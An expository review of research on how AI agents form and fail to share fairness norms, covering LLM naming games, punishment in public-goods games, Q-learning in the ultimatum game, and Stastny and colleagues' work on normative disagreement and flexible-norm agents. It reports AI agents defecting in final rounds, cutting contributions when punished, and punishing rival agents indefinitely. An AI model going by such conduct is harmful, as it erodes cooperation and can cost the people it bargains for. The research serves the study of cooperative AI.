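Bin Tareaf's naming games suggest that prior knowledge and interaction both matter. Six of his models reached agreement at 50 meetings, the earliest point his test could detect, and in the five whose records he kept, the first twenty meetings were all matches. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When he shuffled the lists, as Flint Ashery and colleagues had done earlier, those five models took 75 to 129 meetings and still settled on the same name. A standard mathematical model without prior preferences takes about 2,000 meetings.

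Rewarding agents for choosing different names did not reverse their convergence, which Bin Tareaf counts in the result's favour. But this counts against an evolutionary explanation, because agents that converge when matching loses them points are not solving a coordination problem.

The naming game also leaves out the conflict of interest that makes fairness difficult, since agents don't care which letter wins. Even when agents converge in a game with conflicting interests, they may not have a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) questions studies that treat convergence in repeated social dilemmas as evidence of a norm, since social norms depend on shared expectations. Agents might all demand half because they run on the same model, and each might keep doing so after the others stopped.

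Punishment may not help AI agents keep a norm. Bin Tareaf let groups of four AI agents contribute to a common fund, with or without the option to pay to punish other members. The option raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Full records of who did what are of little use for enforcing a norm if agents respond to punishment by contributing less.

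Language models that adjust only to their immediate situation may be slow to abandon a bad norm. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes artificial societies that start out altruistic, selfish or mixed. The agents could not directly copy each other's strategies, which kept their behaviour closer to the norm they started with. If AI agents trade with each other daily, developers may have to do most of the copying between them.

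### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn from numerical rewards, allow a cleaner test because they need no human text. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward action a will bring in situation s. After receiving reward r and reaching situation s′, the learner updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)].

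The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning agents can reach fair divisions in the ultimatum game without outside incentives. In a version played on a grid, they became fairer than players who imitated successful neighbours. Fairness was generally higher when agents gave more weight to past experience (a low learning rate, α) and to future rewards (a high discount factor, γ). The effect of weighting future rewards resembles the role of patience in the folk theorem, though the agents find their strategies by trial and error.

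These results show that interaction can produce something like fairness in artificial agents that have never read about it. But the learners are very simple, and the researcher chooses which situations they can distinguish and which divisions they can propose. *Decoding fairness* (2024) also applies Q-learning to the ultimatum game and analyzes how fairness can fail to emerge. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives learners fairness as a second goal besides their own payoff. Responders' strategies did not change steadily in one direction as the pressure for fairness rose. Because the designer supplied the goal, this work is more useful for predicting how agents built to be fair will behave than for explaining where fairness comes from.

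Artificial agents may also influence the norms of the people they deal with. In the evolutionary model in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), AI agents that received offers spread fairness better than those that made them. AI proposers had no effect when people strongly favoured more successful strategies. This fits the earlier account of how refusals sustain fair offers, since a generous proposer gives other proposers no reason to be generous.

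People seem willing to accept AI agents that bargain on someone's behalf. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people think a language model acting for someone should make offers that are neither ungenerous nor too generous. They did not object to models that enforce fairness when responding to others' offers.

### Where one-time rivals could get a norm

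Two rival agents trained on similar human writing would both know about equal division and the Nash solution, but they would not know from this which to use. They might also regard human norms as facts about people and not as guidance for themselves. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the only model with special training in reasoning was the only one to set its threshold at the level the payoffs required. A result from one small model is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that more capable agents will rely less on human examples and more on the incentives they face.

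Rivals could use their earlier dealings as a precedent, perhaps from a time when they were weaker and traded often. But an irreversible bargain is like the last round of a repeated game, and good behaviour in earlier rounds may not continue. Affonso found that in ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds.

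A precedent about how to divide things is more robust than a habit of cooperation. A player does better by defecting in the last round of the Prisoners' Dilemma, but the customary division in the demand game is still an equilibrium even if the two players will never meet again. The precedent could still fail if the balance of power had shifted since it arose, because the stronger player might try to set a new one.

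Without a precedent, the rivals might look for a division that stands out to both of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this ability with a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players look at disks on a nine-by-nine board and, without talking, assign each disk to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, the player assigned it gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. With ten disks there are 1,024 equilibria, one for each way of dividing them. The model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative player when matched against recorded human choices.

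The disks' positions on the board give players a cue to coordinate on, but rivals of unequal strength may have too many such cues. In the war example, where A has a 0.7 probability of winning, both a 50–50 and a 70–30 split stand out, and each rival would probably first notice the one that suits it better.

The rivals could also reach the same answer by reasoning in the same way. Two copies of one model, given the same information and asked what both sides should get, would usually agree. Agreement is much less certain between rivals from different developers. Affonso's models performed similarly in auctions and other competitive games but differed greatly in cooperation, so agents can be equally good at strategic reasoning and still behave very differently when there are several ways to cooperate.

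### Reasonable but incompatible norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) considers developers who train their agents separately and then let them interact. Each agent may follow a defensible principle for choosing between agreements, but the agents may fail to agree because their principles differ. The paper calls this normative disagreement.

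Agents that follow different impartial rules can fail to coordinate, as a version of the honeymoon couple's problem shows. Two players must choose the same concert. If one concert pays them 3 and 2 and the other pays 2 and 3, tossing a coin gives each an average of 2.5, and every impartial rule recommends it. But suppose Bach pays them 4 and 1 while Stravinsky pays 2 each. Bach has the higher total, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss maximises the product of their average payoffs (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert). If one player goes to Bach on utilitarian grounds and the other goes to Stravinsky on egalitarian ones, both get nothing.

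Developers could easily give their agents different rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), for example, bases a benchmark for negotiating agents on Rubinstein's bargaining game. Training agents on such a benchmark might push them towards the Nash solution, while rewarding equal benefits would push them towards equal gains.

The table shows what happens in the war example if each agent demands exactly what its rule gives it.

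| | B follows the Nash solution and demands 31.7 | B follows equal gains and demands 25.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the Nash solution and demands 68.3** | Agreement | 6.2 units left over |
| **A follows equal gains and demands 74.5** | War | Agreement |

When A follows equal gains and B follows the Nash solution, their demands add up to 106.2 and they fight over a difference of 6.2 units. Either rule would leave A better off than war by the equivalent of at least 29 units and B by at least 18, so each would much prefer the other's rule to war.

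If the agents swap rules, they don't fight and some of the resource is left over. So differing principles are dangerous mainly when each agent's principle favours that agent. This may happen often, because developers can choose among several respectable principles and have a reason to prefer the one that serves them best.

If the agents cared only about their own utility, they would sometimes give way. A should insist on 74.5 units only if it thinks the chance that B will also insist is below about 15 per cent, and the threshold for B is about 20 per cent. If each insisted just often enough to leave the other indifferent, they would go to war about 3 per cent of the time. An agent that treats its rule as a matter of principle doesn't make this calculation, so firm moral commitments can make war more likely.

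Agents with the same rule can also disagree about how to apply it. If A counts each unit of B's utility double, A gets 83.1 units under the equal-gains rule instead of 74.5. Rivals with no shared history have no obvious way to choose a scale for comparing their utilities.

Stastny and colleagues also trained agents to play games with this structure. In one game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins require both players to cooperate but benefit one more than the other, while others are available to a single player. Utilitarian agents always take the shared coins. Agents that dislike inequality let the worse-off player take some of the single-player coins as compensation.

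On a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best result by either standard), pairs with the same principle scored 0.82 (utilitarian) and 0.95 (inequality-averse). A utilitarian agent in the first position and an inequality-averse one in the second scored only 0.12, but the score was 0.92 with the positions reversed. The likely reason, as in the war example, is that the players clash when the worse-off one expects compensation that the better-off one does not think is due, but get along when the better-off one is willing to give compensation that the other doesn't ask for.

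The programs punished partners that broke the agreed pattern, and sometimes treated a partner's attempt to be fair by a different standard as a breach. Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games, two agents with incompatible norms can punish each other indefinitely, each getting no more than its minimax payoff. In these games, the threats that keep a shared convention stable make disagreement between conventions much more harmful.

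Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have no explicit principles. Other programs learned in pairs without being given a rule for choosing between outcomes. In a repeated version of the concert game, different pairs learned different efficient outcomes, and agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate. In the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, agents from different pairs cooperated without difficulty.

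### Flexibility and its price

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose building agents that can follow more than one norm. Such an agent checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another norm on its list. If it does, the agent picks again from the list, either at random or with a preference for some norms over others. It punishes the partner only if the behaviour fits none of them.

In the coin game, the score for pairing a utilitarian agent with an inequality-averse one rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the inequality-averse agent became flexible, and to 0.91 when only the utilitarian agent did. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common.

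The method works only if the agents have time to adjust. If two agents choose at random between the same two principles after every failure, they have an even chance of matching each time and will almost certainly match within ten attempts. Daily traders could tolerate the failures along the way. The rivals can't risk a failed attempt, but only their final commitment has to be irreversible, so they could test many proposals in conversation first if neither gained by holding out.

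Each agent may gain by holding out for the solution it prefers, because a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If A accepts both the Nash solution and equal gains while B accepts only the Nash solution, they will settle on the Nash solution, and B gains 6.2 units by holding out. If both agents reason this way, they will fail to agree.

Stastny and colleagues show that flexibility always has a drawback of this kind. Suppose each of two norms is an equilibrium when both players follow it. When players follow different norms, neither can get more than the lower of the two payoffs that the norms would have given that player. Otherwise, that player would have a reason to abandon one of the norms even when the other player followed it. In the war example, the limit is 68.3 units for A and 25.5 for B, which is what they get when each follows the rule that favours the other. An agent that reliably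 does better against partners with different norms is no longer following an equilibrium strategy, so some other agent can take advantage of it.

A compromise could start from these lower amounts and divide the remaining 6.2 units equally, giving A 71.4 units and B 28.6. This avoids war without requiring either agent to give up its principle. But the agents have to agree on which principles count. If A could persuade B that only equal gains was reasonable, A would get 74.5 units.

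The agents could shorten the list by excluding rules that depend on the scale used to measure utility, since strangers have no shared scale. Of the four rules that Stastny and colleagues compare, this leaves the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. In the war example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 67.8 units, half a unit less than the Nash solution, so the remaining disagreement would be small, at least in this case. But an egalitarian or a utilitarian who thinks that fairness requires comparing people's gains would have no reason to exclude the other rules.

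Stastny and colleagues also suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use. This is easier now than in 2021 because language models can debate principles in ordinary language. But discussion alone does not remove the conflict of interest, since A can sincerely argue for equal gains while B sincerely argues for the Nash solution. Developers could instead agree on a common rule before they know whose agents will be stronger.
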